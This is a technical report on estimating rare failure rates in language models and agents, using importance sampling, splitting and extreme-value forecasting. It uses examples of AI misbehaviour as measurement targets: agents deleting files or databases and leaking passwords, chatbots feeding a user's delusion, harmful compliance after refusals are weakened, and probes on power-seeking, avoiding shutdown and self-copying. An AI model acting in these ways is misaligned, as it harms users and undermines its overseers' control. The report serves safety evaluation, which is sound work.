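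At 100 turns, about 800 of the million sessions carry half of the total weight. An evaluator who ran only 1,000 sessions would have a 46% chance of drawing none of those 800. A test that missed them all would, on average, recover only half of the weight it should, and its estimate would usually be too low.

These figures describe the weights of all sessions, but the estimate uses only the weights of failed ones. A proposal that raised the probability of every failed session by the same factor would avoid the collapse. In practice, an altered model also writes slightly differently on turns unrelated to the failure, which adds noise to the weights of failed sessions too.

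The assumed variance of 0.1 per turn may be optimistic. Early in training, Yang and colleagues aimed for a remaining share of 0.5%. Under the normal assumption, this corresponds to a variance of about 5.3 over an output of at most 50 tokens, more than half of what the example allows for 100 complete turns. Their estimates were still useful at 50 tokens. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the saving, including training, fell from a factor of about 1,750 at 10 tokens to about 950 at 50. A 100-turn conversation can contain 20,000 tokens of replies, and these results don't show how well the method would work at that length.

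Yang and colleagues observe that only generated tokens add factors to the weight, so a long history adds none if the model only reads it. An evaluator could therefore take a logged prefix of 199 turns, have a steered model write the reply at turn 200, and weight only that reply.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Effective sample size measures variation among the weights that the evaluator has observed, so it does not reveal a kind of failure that the proposal almost never produces.

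Suppose the altered agent from the first example deletes files in half of its runs but leaks a password in only 1 of 100,000. The estimate is still unbiased because the proposal covers both failures. But each leak now has a weight of 8, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no leaks. Without a leak, the evaluator sees about 500 file deletions and estimates a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 2.1, when the true rate is 10 in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of tests, a leak appears and the estimate is about 80 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average over all tests correct, but almost every individual test gives an underestimate with a range too narrow to include the true rate.

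The effective sample size among all 1,000 runs is about 500, the same as with the well-balanced proposal. Among the failed runs, it equals the number of failed runs, because every file deletion has the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn generally that unobserved routes to the event can make the true error arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

The evaluator would need about 69,000 runs of the altered agent for an even chance of seeing one leak, compared with about 8,700 runs under plain sampling. This proposal produces 5,000 times as many failures as plain sampling, but by the error formula it needs 6.4 times as many runs for the same precision.

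A real proposal can easily be lopsided in this way. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse makes it more likely to answer harmful requests, but may barely raise the chance of a failure that involves no refusal, such as gradually coming to endorse a user's delusion over 50 turns. Long sessions also have more routes to the same failure, because the decisive step can occur at different turns and after different histories. Yang and colleagues found smaller savings when three words could appear in any order, which suggests that covering many routes is difficult even in ten tokens.

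### Altering only some of the turns

The evaluator can limit the number of factors in the weight by using the altered model on only a few turns. This extends the method of Angell and colleagues, who switched between models within a reply. Suppose the altered model writes five replies in a 100-turn session and the original model writes the rest, which add no factors to the weight. The variance in the example then falls from 10 to 0.5, and a million sessions have an effective sample size of about 600,000.

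This works if the failure depends on one or two unusual replies and the evaluator knows roughly where they occur. It works less well when a failure builds up gradually. If a failure requires three separate steps, each with a 1% chance, the failure rate is 1 in a million. Making one step nearly certain raises the rate only to 1 in 10,000, so the evaluator would still need tens of thousands of sessions to see a few failures.

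The simplest version samples only the next reply after a logged prefix. The evaluator draws prefixes at random, has the altered model write one reply to each, and averages the weighted failures to get a rate per turn. This could extend replay to rarer failures than plain sampling can measure, provided the failures are rare because the model seldom writes such outputs, not because the prefixes that lead to them are rare. The earlier replies in each prefix would still come from an older model.

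### Limiting how far probabilities can change

Another option is to alter every turn but limit the size of each change. If the proposal changes the probability of any reply by at most a factor of 1.1 in either direction, a million sessions of 100 turns still have an effective sample size of at least 400,000. A failure that needs a push in the same direction at every turn could become up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely, but one that depends on a single rare reply would become at most 10% more likely. This approach therefore suits gradual failures, while large changes on a few turns suit sudden ones. An evaluator who does not know which kind to expect would have to try both.

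A rule that no token may become more than twice as likely limits how common the failure can become, but the proposal can still make other tokens nearly impossible. A failure that contains one of those tokens would have a very large weight, so the evaluator also needs a lower limit on the proposal's probabilities.

Mixing in the original model limits how large the weights can get, but the limit depends on how the evaluator mixes. Angell and colleagues mixed at every token. With equal shares, each token's factor can be at most 2, but the product over a 200-token reply can be as large as 2²⁰⁰. The evaluator can instead choose one model at the start to generate the whole session. If 10% of sessions come from the original model, and each weight uses the combined probability under both models, no weight exceeds 10, whatever the session's length. Kim and colleagues used the same protection for their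 problems. It prevents a very bad estimate, but it can't restore importance sampling's efficiency. If the altered model's sessions are too unlike the original's, the evaluator has little useful data beyond the 10% of sessions that came from plain sampling.

### Extrapolating between two models

Logit path extrapolation avoids importance weights. It needs a less safe version of the model, such as one with its refusal direction removed. Each model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The evaluator combines the two models' logits in varying proportions to create a series of intermediate models, and measures how often each one complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mix approaches the original model. The evaluator fits a line to the mixes that comply often enough to measure but less than half the time, then extends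 it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

In experiments with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to sort harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate the requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. A method can rank requests well and still misjudge the actual rates. This method also outperformed importance sampling in the test, but the importance sampling used the fully altered model as its proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues had made to bring the proposal closer to the target.

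The estimate may be too low if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model insults a user with one word once in a million replies and with another word once in 100,000, while the less safe version often uses the first word and almost never the second. As the evaluator mixes in more of the less safe version, only the first insult becomes more common. Extending the fitted line back to the original model then gives a rate of about 1 in a million, but the true combined rate is 11 times higher. The evaluator would not see the error in the data, because 100 samples per mix can measure rates only down to about 1%, far above the rate at which the second insult would make the curve level off.

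Importance sampling with a lopsided proposal has the same weakness, but its estimate eventually converges to the true rate as the sample grows, provided the proposal covers every failure. A larger sample doesn't fix extrapolation if the true relationship bends, because the fitted line still converges to the wrong rate.

In principle, the evaluator could apply logit path extrapolation to entire conversations. The method requires only a count of failures at each mix, so it has no weights that could collapse in a long session. But the experiments used single requests, and the straight line is an observed pattern with no theory to support it. In a long session, an intermediate model's early replies change what the user writes next, so a small change in the mix could produce very different conversations and bend the curve sharply.

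## How does splitting reach failures that build up over a session?

Some failures happen in stages. A chatbot that ends up helping a user plan a confrontation with the neighbors may first have sympathized with the user's suspicions, then agreed with them. With plain sampling, almost no sessions reach even the first stage. In splitting, the evaluator copies the sessions that do and continues each copy separately, so the later stages have more chances to occur. The evaluator divides the original session's probability among its copies, so copying does not inflate the estimate.

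Physicists developed splitting around 1950 to estimate how much radiation gets through a thick shield. Almost no simulated neutrons reached the far side, so the physicists drew imaginary surfaces inside the shield. Whenever a neutron crossed one, they replaced it with several neutrons of proportionally smaller weight.

### Turning one small probability into several larger ones

Suppose a failure has *K* stages, *L*₁ to *L*ₖ, and a session can reach each stage only through the one before. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

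*p* = P(*L*₁) × P(*L*₂ given *L*₁) × … × P(*L*ₖ given *L*ₖ₋₁)

With six stages of probability 0.1 each, the failure rate is 1 in a million. But an evaluator can measure a probability of 0.1 well with 1,000 runs, about 100 of which will succeed. If the six estimates are independent, their squared relative errors approximately add up:

(relative error)² ≈ 6 × (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.054

Splitting gives a relative error of about 23% with 6,000 runs that each cover one stage. Plain sampling would need about 18 million complete runs to be as precise. For a failure with nine such stages, which happens once in a billion sessions, splitting would need 9,000 one-stage runs for a relative error of 28%, and plain sampling would need about 12 billion complete runs.

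This calculation assumes that each stage begins with 1,000 independent sessions, drawn from all the sessions that could have reached it. In practice, the evaluator has about 100 survivors and copies each about ten times. Copying does no harm if every survivor has the same chance of going further. But suppose that only 1 in 100 sessions that survive the first stage can ever end in failure. Then there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 survivors can, and copying them will never produce a failure.

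### Weighted Ensemble step by step

Weighted Ensemble is a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulations of proteins binding to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their version estimates how often a model's response to one fixed prompt contains a failure:

1. Start *N* empty responses, each with weight 1/*N*.
2. Have the unchanged model extend every response to the next checkpoint, a set number of tokens later.
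3. Compute a progress score for each partial response, a number that indicates how close it is to the failure, and group responses with similar scores.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that contain the failure.

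Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with weight 0.001, and ten of them have a high score. If the high-scoring and low-scoring groups get 500 places each, the ten high-scoring responses will have about 50 copies each, and each copy will have a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. In the other group, many of the 990 responses are dropped, and each of the 500 places has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198. The total weight is still 1.

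The estimate is unbiased for any progress score. Take a response of weight *w*, in a group with total weight *W* and *n* places. Each place goes to this response with probability *w*/*W* and has weight *W*/*n*, so the expected weight of all its copies is

*n* × (*w*/*W*) × (*W*/*n*) = *w*

Copying leaves the weight of each response unchanged on average, and the unchanged model writes everything that follows, so even random scores would give the right answer on average. The evaluator may also change the score or the groups between checkpoints, as long as the choice uses only what has happened so far. Because splitting uses no altered model, the evaluator does not need token probabilities, and no product of probability ratios can collapse as the session grows.

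The score does affect how much the estimate varies. Let *v*(*h*) be the probability that a response with prefix *h* will end in failure. Redrawing one group adds *W*²*V*/*n* to the estimate's variance, where *V* is the variance of *v*(*h*) among the group's members. If all the members have the same *v*(*h*), it makes no difference which ones the draw keeps. If the group mixes a few dangerous prefixes with many harmless ones, the draw may discard the dangerous ones by chance. A useful score therefore only has to group prefixes with similar values of *v*(*h*), and doesn't have to estimate *v*(*h*) itself.

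Grouping prefixes by an uninformative score can give a higher variance than not grouping them at all. Suppose an evaluator puts a random 1% of prefixes in their own group and gives that group half the places. Only half the places are left to represent the other 99% of the probability, which nearly doubles the variance from that checkpoint. Adding groups can also increase the variance. Liu and colleagues show that when groups share the places equally, doubling the number of groups helps only if it more than halves a weighted measure of the variation within them. The best way to assign places resembles Neyman allocation in stratified sampling and, like it, depends on unknown quantities, in this case *v*(*h*).

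### Results on toxic stories and harmful requests

In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet. A classifier labeled each continuation as toxic or not. About a million plain samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 toxic stories in 100,000. Each run of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 samples. The same number of plain samples would have an 84% chance of including no toxic story.

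Liu and colleagues tried several progress scores. One was the classifier's rating of the unfinished story. Others first grouped the stories by the model's internal activity, then switched to the classifier's rating at the eighth checkpoint. In the table, a gain of 2 means that plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

| Progress score | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that found nothing | Gain |
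|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity averaged over all tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Internal activity at the latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The best score halved the number of samples needed, while the classifier's rating alone was considerably worse than plain sampling. The first few words of a story that will turn toxic often contain nothing toxic, so the classifier gives similar early ratings to stories that are likely to turn toxic and stories that aren't. The model's internal activity apparently differs between the two sooner than the ratings do.

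Even with the best score, a single run was unreliable. The standard deviation between runs was 1.6 times the reference rate, and reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8 million for plain sampling. The reference rate is also uncertain because it corresponds to only 13 toxic stories. Its 95% range is about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. The gain is proportional to this rate, so the twofold gain could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 3.7-fold.

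The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. Failures were much more common in this test. The last column below is calculated from the reference rate.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted Ensemble, mean and spread | Expected spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
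| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference rates than the two alternatives, both of which alter how the model generates text. But plain sampling would have been about as precise for disinformation and probably more precise for hate. Splitting hardly increased the share of harmful answers, which was 2.9% of final responses for disinformation, barely above the reference rate, and only 2.3% for hate. This may be because the model's first few words determine whether it refuses, which leaves little to build up afterward. Splitting did seem to help with illegal goods, the rarest of the three categories, although five runs are too few to measure well how much the estimates vary.

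Splitting also lets evaluators grade the same responses again under a new definition of failure, because the weights stay valid for any definition. This is useful because evaluators often find new kinds of failure while reading transcripts. Liu and colleagues tested this with a different story by lowering the toxicity threshold after generating the samples, which raised the reference rate to 28.9 per 100,000. Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0. Samples from the two alternatives gave estimates of only about 11 and 12 because they had concentrated on the original definition.

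### Splitting over inputs

A half-finished response can continue in many ways, so its copies soon differ. If the evaluator is instead looking for rare inputs, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the copies stay identical. The evaluator then has to alter each copy slightly and accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the copies representative of the intended distribution.

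*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting. In each round, the algorithm sets a threshold from the current scores, so the evaluator doesn't choose the stages in advance. It then discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and alters the copies. The paper's version, GA-AMLS, alters the activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Unlike text, which can change only in jumps, an activation can move smoothly toward the region where a given token ranks first.

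The tests of GA-AMLS used Wu and Hilton's rare-token problem, again with models of one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss function penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS has its own bias because its alterations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. If the fit is poor in the tail, more samples will not correct the estimate. The method also applies only to a single next token, and a failure spread over 100 turns does not correspond to any one activation.

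In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a related method, subset simulation, to whole prompts. Their system, RareTrap, turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary, and changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt. They looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power.

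A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort shows how the method works. The researchers started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. They altered these to make a new set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth of responses had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the step raised the cutoff to 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate of responses that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 calls to the model, in which plain sampling would have found about one such response.

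The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting was 1.3%. In nearly all of these cases, the model used up the entire budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap agreed with plain sampling in four settings where they compared the two, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

They also say that these rates do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Building the prompts from a different small model's vocabulary could also change the rates greatly. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of highly repetitive responses was 5.0% with one vocabulary and 0.09% with another. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

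RareTrap uses response length as its progress score, which works unusually well because a response must pass 8,118 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Length therefore always shows how far a response has left to go. A yes-or-no judge of whether an agent leaked a password doesn't measure how close the agent came.

### Regenerated endings and learned scores

Dorman and colleagues use a method from chemistry called transition path sampling, which needs no population of copies. It starts with one complete response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favoring higher scores. In an example from their conference slides, "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?" becomes "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling." The method keeps the new version because it is harder to read, which the score rewards. After many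 steps, with preferences of different strengths, a statistical formula combines the results into probabilities for the original model.

They used this to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, another small story model, writes something very hard to read in 100 tokens. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, it reached probabilities far too small for plain sampling to measure. According to the slides, this was a 100-million-fold improvement. The most extreme estimates are rough. Some changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so the researchers consider those accurate only to an order of magnitude.

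The hardest texts were often very repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula treats as a very long word. A progress score for misbehavior could mislead an evaluator in the same way, by giving high scores to sessions that are no closer to the failure. Dorman and colleagues expect that when most responses lack a property, evaluators will have to build a smoother substitute score that correlates well with it.

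Another option is to train the score. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a "twist function" to approximate *v*(*h*), the chance that a partial response will end in failure. The algorithm copies partial responses whose estimated chance of failure has risen and drops others. As with Weighted Ensemble, the estimate of the failure rate is unbiased even if the twist function is poor.

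They also tested it on toxic stories, with a threshold so strict that finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Copying guided by the learned function eventually gave accurate estimates. Letting the function also influence the choice of each token, which makes the method a form of importance sampling, gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Copying then brought no further benefit.

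Twisted sequential Monte Carlo did less well in the later comparison by Liu and colleagues. On the cabinet story, 12.5% of its runs found nothing, and the spread between runs implies that it was about half as efficient as plain sampling (a gain of about 0.5), not counting the compute used for training. The same calculation gives a gain of about 0.6 for the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. A learned score can be excellent, but training it requires failures or near-failures, which are scarce when the event is rare.

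### A version for long sessions

All these experiments used single responses or single tokens. The following adaptation of Weighted Ensemble to whole sessions is a proposal that none of the studies above tested.

The evaluator starts several thousand sessions between the model and a user simulator and pauses them every ten or twenty turns. At each checkpoint, a judge reads every transcript from the beginning and gives it a progress score. The evaluator groups the sessions, copies some and drops others as before, and lets the rest continue. Sessions that have failed or ended keep their weight but need no more copies. At the end, the total weight of the failed sessions is the estimated misbehavior rate per session.

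Copying a session means copying everything that could affect what happens next. For a chatbot, this includes the full history, any summary that has replaced part of it, and the simulated user's hidden traits and goals. Giving the simulated user a new personality halfway through would create a session that could not occur under the target distribution. For an agent, the evaluator must also save the files, databases and running programs, and give each copy its own version so that deleting a file in one copy doesn't delete it in the others. Emails and live websites can't be copied, so the evaluator would have to simulate them.

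Each copy must continue with new random choices. If the evaluator restores the random number generator's state along with everything else, all the copies will continue identically. The user simulator should also write a new reply for each copy, because the user's reaction often determines whether a conversation escalates. A real user can't repeat the same conversation 50 times, so the result applies only to conversations with the simulated user.

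A judge's rating of mild misbehavior could serve as the progress score. In the more serious cases that Sharma and colleagues studied, the distortion of reality usually grew over the conversation, so mild distortion at turn 20 may well be a warning sign. Mistakes in the progress score make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, unlike mistakes in the final decision about whether a session failed, which do.

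### Gradual and sudden failures

Suppose again that a failure requires three separate steps, each with a 1% chance, for an overall rate of 1 in a million. The first step can happen only in turns 1 to 30, the second in turns 31 to 60 and the third in turns 61 to 90, and the judge can tell whether each has happened. Out of 3,000 sessions, about 30 will have taken the first step by turn 30. The evaluator replaces nearly all the others with copies of those 30, keeping the total at 3,000, and does the same at turn 60 with the sessions that have taken the second step. About 30 of the final sessions fail, each with a weight of about 1 in 30 million, and the estimated failure rate has a relative error of about 32%.

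Plain sampling would need nearly 10 million sessions for the same precision. At the 99th-percentile price in Zhu and colleagues' coding data, those sessions would cost about $1.8 billion. The 3,000 sessions used in splitting would cost about $534,000, plus the cost of the judge's reading at each checkpoint.

Now suppose that an agent has the same 1-in-a-million chance of deleting a database, and that nothing earlier in the session makes this more or less likely. All sessions at a checkpoint are then equally likely to fail, so no score can identify the riskier ones. In a test of 3,000 sessions, plain sampling has a 0.3% chance of producing the failure, and splitting can do no better. If splitting weights the sessions unequally, its estimate is less precise than that of plain sampling.

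Even when a failure looks sudden in the transcript, the model's internal activity may show earlier signs of it, as it did with the toxic stories. The evaluator could also split within the turn, at checkpoints a few tokens apart, in case the harmful command develops gradually while the model reasons. If neither works, importance sampling on the turns where the failure could happen is a better choice.

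Some failures can come about both through visible steps and through calm conversations that the judge rates as harmless. Suppose the three visible steps lead to the harm at a rate of 1 in a million and calm conversations lead to it at a rate of 4 in a million, so the true rate is 5 in a million. Even if the evaluator reserves half of the 3,000 places for low-scoring sessions, more than 99% of tests will contain no calm failure and will give an estimate of about 1 in a million. In the rare test that does contain one, it adds roughly 660 per million to the estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, but it has the same weakness as one from a lopsided proposal in importance sampling.

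### When the survivors share one ancestor

Each round of copying leaves fewer distinct histories. In the three-step example, the 30 or so failures at the end would typically descend from only about 14 of the original 3,000 sessions. This doesn't harm the estimate in this example, because every session that has taken a given step has the same chance of taking the next.

Usually the chances will differ. Suppose that in 1 session out of 1,000, the simulated user says by turn 20 that they have stopped taking medication for psychosis, and that half of these sessions end in failure while no others do. A test that starts with 1,000 sessions contains one such session on average, but 37% of tests contain none and give an estimate of zero. If a test contains exactly one and the evaluator makes 500 copies of it, about 250 will fail. The evaluator can then estimate the chance of failure after the user's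 remark to within about four percentage points. But the evaluator still has only one session from which to estimate how often users make such a remark, so the relative error of the overall rate is about 100%. Plain sampling with the same number of sessions would have a relative error of 141%, so the hundreds of copies improve the estimate very little. The 250 failures also begin with the same 20 turns and show only one way for the conversation to go wrong.

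The usual measure of effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because it counts copies as if they were independent. When Liu and colleagues used only the toxicity rating as the score, 97% of the final stories were toxic, and the effective sample size was about 750. That many independent samples would give a relative error of about 4%. The actual standard deviation between runs was more than 2.5 times the mean estimate, most likely because the toxic stories in each run descended from a few early prefixes.

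Evaluators can record how many original sessions the failures descend from, and start with more sessions if that number is small. When the danger depends on a trait the simulated user has from the start, splitting can't create more users with that trait. Evaluators would have to oversample such users at the beginning and correct for the oversampling, as in stratified sampling.

The most direct check is to repeat the whole procedure with new starting sessions. In the three-step example, ten separate runs of 300 sessions would let the evaluator see how much the estimates differ. Their combined relative error would be about 37%, compared with 32% for one run of 3,000. About 14% of the smaller runs would lose every promising session and give an estimate of zero. Leaving those runs out of the average would make it too high.

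## Can severe failures be extrapolated from milder ones?

Importance sampling and splitting produce the failure many times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this may be dangerous when the failure is severe. An evaluator can instead measure how close ordinary sessions come to the failure and extrapolate from the closest ones, much as engineers use a century of river records to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood. This requires a severity score, a number that rises as a session gets closer to the failure. A session counts as failed if its score passes a set target.

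### Two results about extreme values

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent sessions and records the highest severity score. The highest score tends to rise with *n*, so statisticians shift and rescale it by amounts that depend on *n*. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles down at all as *n* grows, it approaches

P(rescaled maximum ≤ *z*) = exp(−(1 + *ξz*)^(−1/*ξ*))

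The shape *ξ* describes how quickly very high scores become rare. If *ξ* is zero, their frequency falls roughly exponentially (the Gumbel case, where the formula becomes exp(−*e*^(−*z*))). If *ξ* is positive, their frequency falls more slowly, and the worst session can be far worse than the second worst (the Fréchet case). If *ξ* is negative, scores have an upper limit (the Weibull case).

The maximum uses only one session from each batch. A second result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, covers every session whose score *S* passes a high threshold *u*. Under the same conditions, the amount by which these scores exceed *u* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

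P(*S* > *u* + *y*, given *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The shape *ξ* is the same as before, and the scale *σ* sets the typical size of the excess. When *ξ* is zero, the right side becomes *e*^(−*y*/*σ*). Multiplying the right side by the share of sessions that pass the threshold gives the misbehavior rate per session.

In an invented example, 1% of sessions pass the threshold, the scale is 0.5, and the target is 3 units above the threshold.

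| Shape | Chance of reaching the target after passing the threshold | Failures per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 32 |

Raising the shape from 0 to 0.3 multiplies the forecast by 13. With a shape of −0.2, scores can't go more than 2.5 units above the threshold, so the failure would be impossible.

Small samples are not enough to distinguish these shapes. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the estimated shape as about (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of sessions above the threshold. A test of 10,000 sessions has about 100 above the threshold. If the true shape is 0.1, the standard error is 0.11, and the 95% range for the shape runs from about −0.12 to 0.32. The usual large-sample approximation, which also allows for uncertainty in the scale, gives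 the forecast a 95% range of about 2 to 43 failures per 100,000 sessions. Plain sampling would need about 17,500 sessions to be as precise, so extrapolation reduces the number of sessions needed by less than half. The reduction is larger when the target is further above the threshold, but the forecast is also much less certain. For a target 6 units above the threshold, the 95% range runs from about 1/76 of the estimate to 76 times the estimate.

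Zhou's experiments show how easily an analyst can get the shape wrong. Zhou had four open models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the completions with Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. In an early test with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it.

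Even those estimates were misleading, because many of the worst scores were squeezed together just below 1. Zhou replaced each score *s* with log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit, and raised the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile. The estimated shapes for the four models then fell from between 0.9 and 1.2 to between −0.18 and 0. On the new scale, two models appeared to have different shapes at one of the five thresholds Zhou tried but not at the other four, so an evaluator should report the forecast for a range of thresholds.

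### Forecasting the riskiest request

A yes-or-no failure has no obvious severity. For single requests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured severity by the elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled response to a given query shows the behavior. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.001. They converted each probability to a score:

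*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

This score has no upper or lower limit. For queries with high scores, they assumed a straight line,

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*. This amounts to a generalized Pareto tail with a shape of exactly zero and a scale of −1/*a*. They fitted *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

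*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints this last step with the opposite sign on *b*.)

Under this assumption, −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 1 in 1,000. −log *p* halves between these two thresholds, so it should halve again with each further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18%. But a slope based on ten scores is uncertain by at least about a third, and a change of that size would move the 18% estimate to 7% or 33%.

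In the main experiment, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four models would answer with a specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of queries above a set risk level, using the probability of a keyword within the sentence, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if every query is asked once. That chance is

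1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Another test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. The aim was to forecast how likely the misaligned answer would be under the worst of up to 90,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The table compares the straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

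| Forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line was more accurate in every row, but an error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of 50. For the highest probability of the harmful sentence, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Errors for the multiple-choice questions were much smaller, partly because a model choosing between two answers often gives each a substantial probability, so a forecast is unlikely to be off by several powers of ten.

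A specific sentence is a poor substitute for harmful answers in general, so in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those containing the keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47, or a factor of 3, when they assumed that the worst new query would be no worse than the worst one already tested.

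The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. The 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives each day are more than six orders of magnitude larger than a 1,000-query evaluation set. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change what they ask.

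Angell and colleagues offer a better measure of each query's risk, because their importance sampling estimates the probability of any harmful answer. They used these estimates for a forecast of their own. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of queries whose risk is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

If one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds *τ*, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, estimated *F* from 30% of them, and reported that this estimate reliably predicted the worst risk among the other 70%.

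This was an easier test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and contained mainly new wordings of the same requests. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so a random split put versions of nearly every request in both sets. Angell and colleagues also took *F* directly from the data without fitting a tail. This method gives a probability of zero for any risk level above the highest in the evaluation set, so it can't forecast anything worse than the evaluator has already measured.

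### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast on WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model would begin its response with an offensive word. They used eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random prompts.

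For each of the eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the highest actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. These results come from evaluation sets of 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest sets Jones and colleagues used. In a set of 44, the ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of the prompts, which is too large a share to be an extreme tail. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B with a similar risk score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Most forecasts of other WildChat scores, such as response length, were also too high on average.

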